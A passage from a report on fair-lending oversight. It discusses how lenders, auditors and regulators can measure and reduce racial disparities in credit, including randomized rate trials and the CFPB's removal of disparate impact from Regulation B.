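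Black and colleagues heard that some fair-lending teams spent much of their effort justifying disparities to regulators rather than reducing them. A regulator can make this harder by asking the lender for a full list of the models it considered, with the results for each, instead of a memo defending the one it chose.

Separate cutoffs for racial groups would usually be unlawful in the United States, but most of the changes discussed here do not require them. A lender can collect better information, drop an unnecessary requirement, lower its prices or simplify its forms for all applicants, then use data on race only to compare the finished policies. Some lenders worry that even this is risky, though several firms in the interviews had approved searches that used group data only to choose among trained models.

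The hardest objection is that a lender does not control the differences in wealth that affect repayment. Measuring the gap does not settle who should close it, but a trial can help separate the effect of those differences from the effect of the lender's own terms. If a lender offers a lower interest rate to a random half of its marginal borrowers and far fewer of them default than in the other half, its usual rate was part of the reason for the low repayment rate.

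### Who should measure what

| | Measures it can produce | What it should do with them |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | Denials, drop-outs, prices, loan sizes and defaults | Compare policies before using them, and run small trials |
| Auditor | The lender's measures recalculated from raw files, and false denial rates as ranges | Check definitions, subgroups and abandoned applications |
| Regulator | Refusals across lenders, and later credit and wealth | Link records, publish results and set common definitions |

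A lender should not be held responsible for the share of people refused by every lender, since it cannot see its competitors' files. A regulator can see those files, and the Philadelphia Fed's linked mortgage records show that such work is feasible on a large scale. Auditors are best placed to report how uncertain an error rate is, because a lender has an incentive to report the most flattering value in the plausible range.

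Lenders may not do this work unless someone checks it. Participants told Black and colleagues that they worried more about regular examinations by regulators than about lawsuits. One said their institution would not carry out its reviews without the legal risk. Those interviews took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B. Before removing it, the agency had announced that it would stop examining lenders for bias on statistical evidence alone. State regulators, investors and the lenders themselves may now have to ask for these figures for loans other than mortgages.
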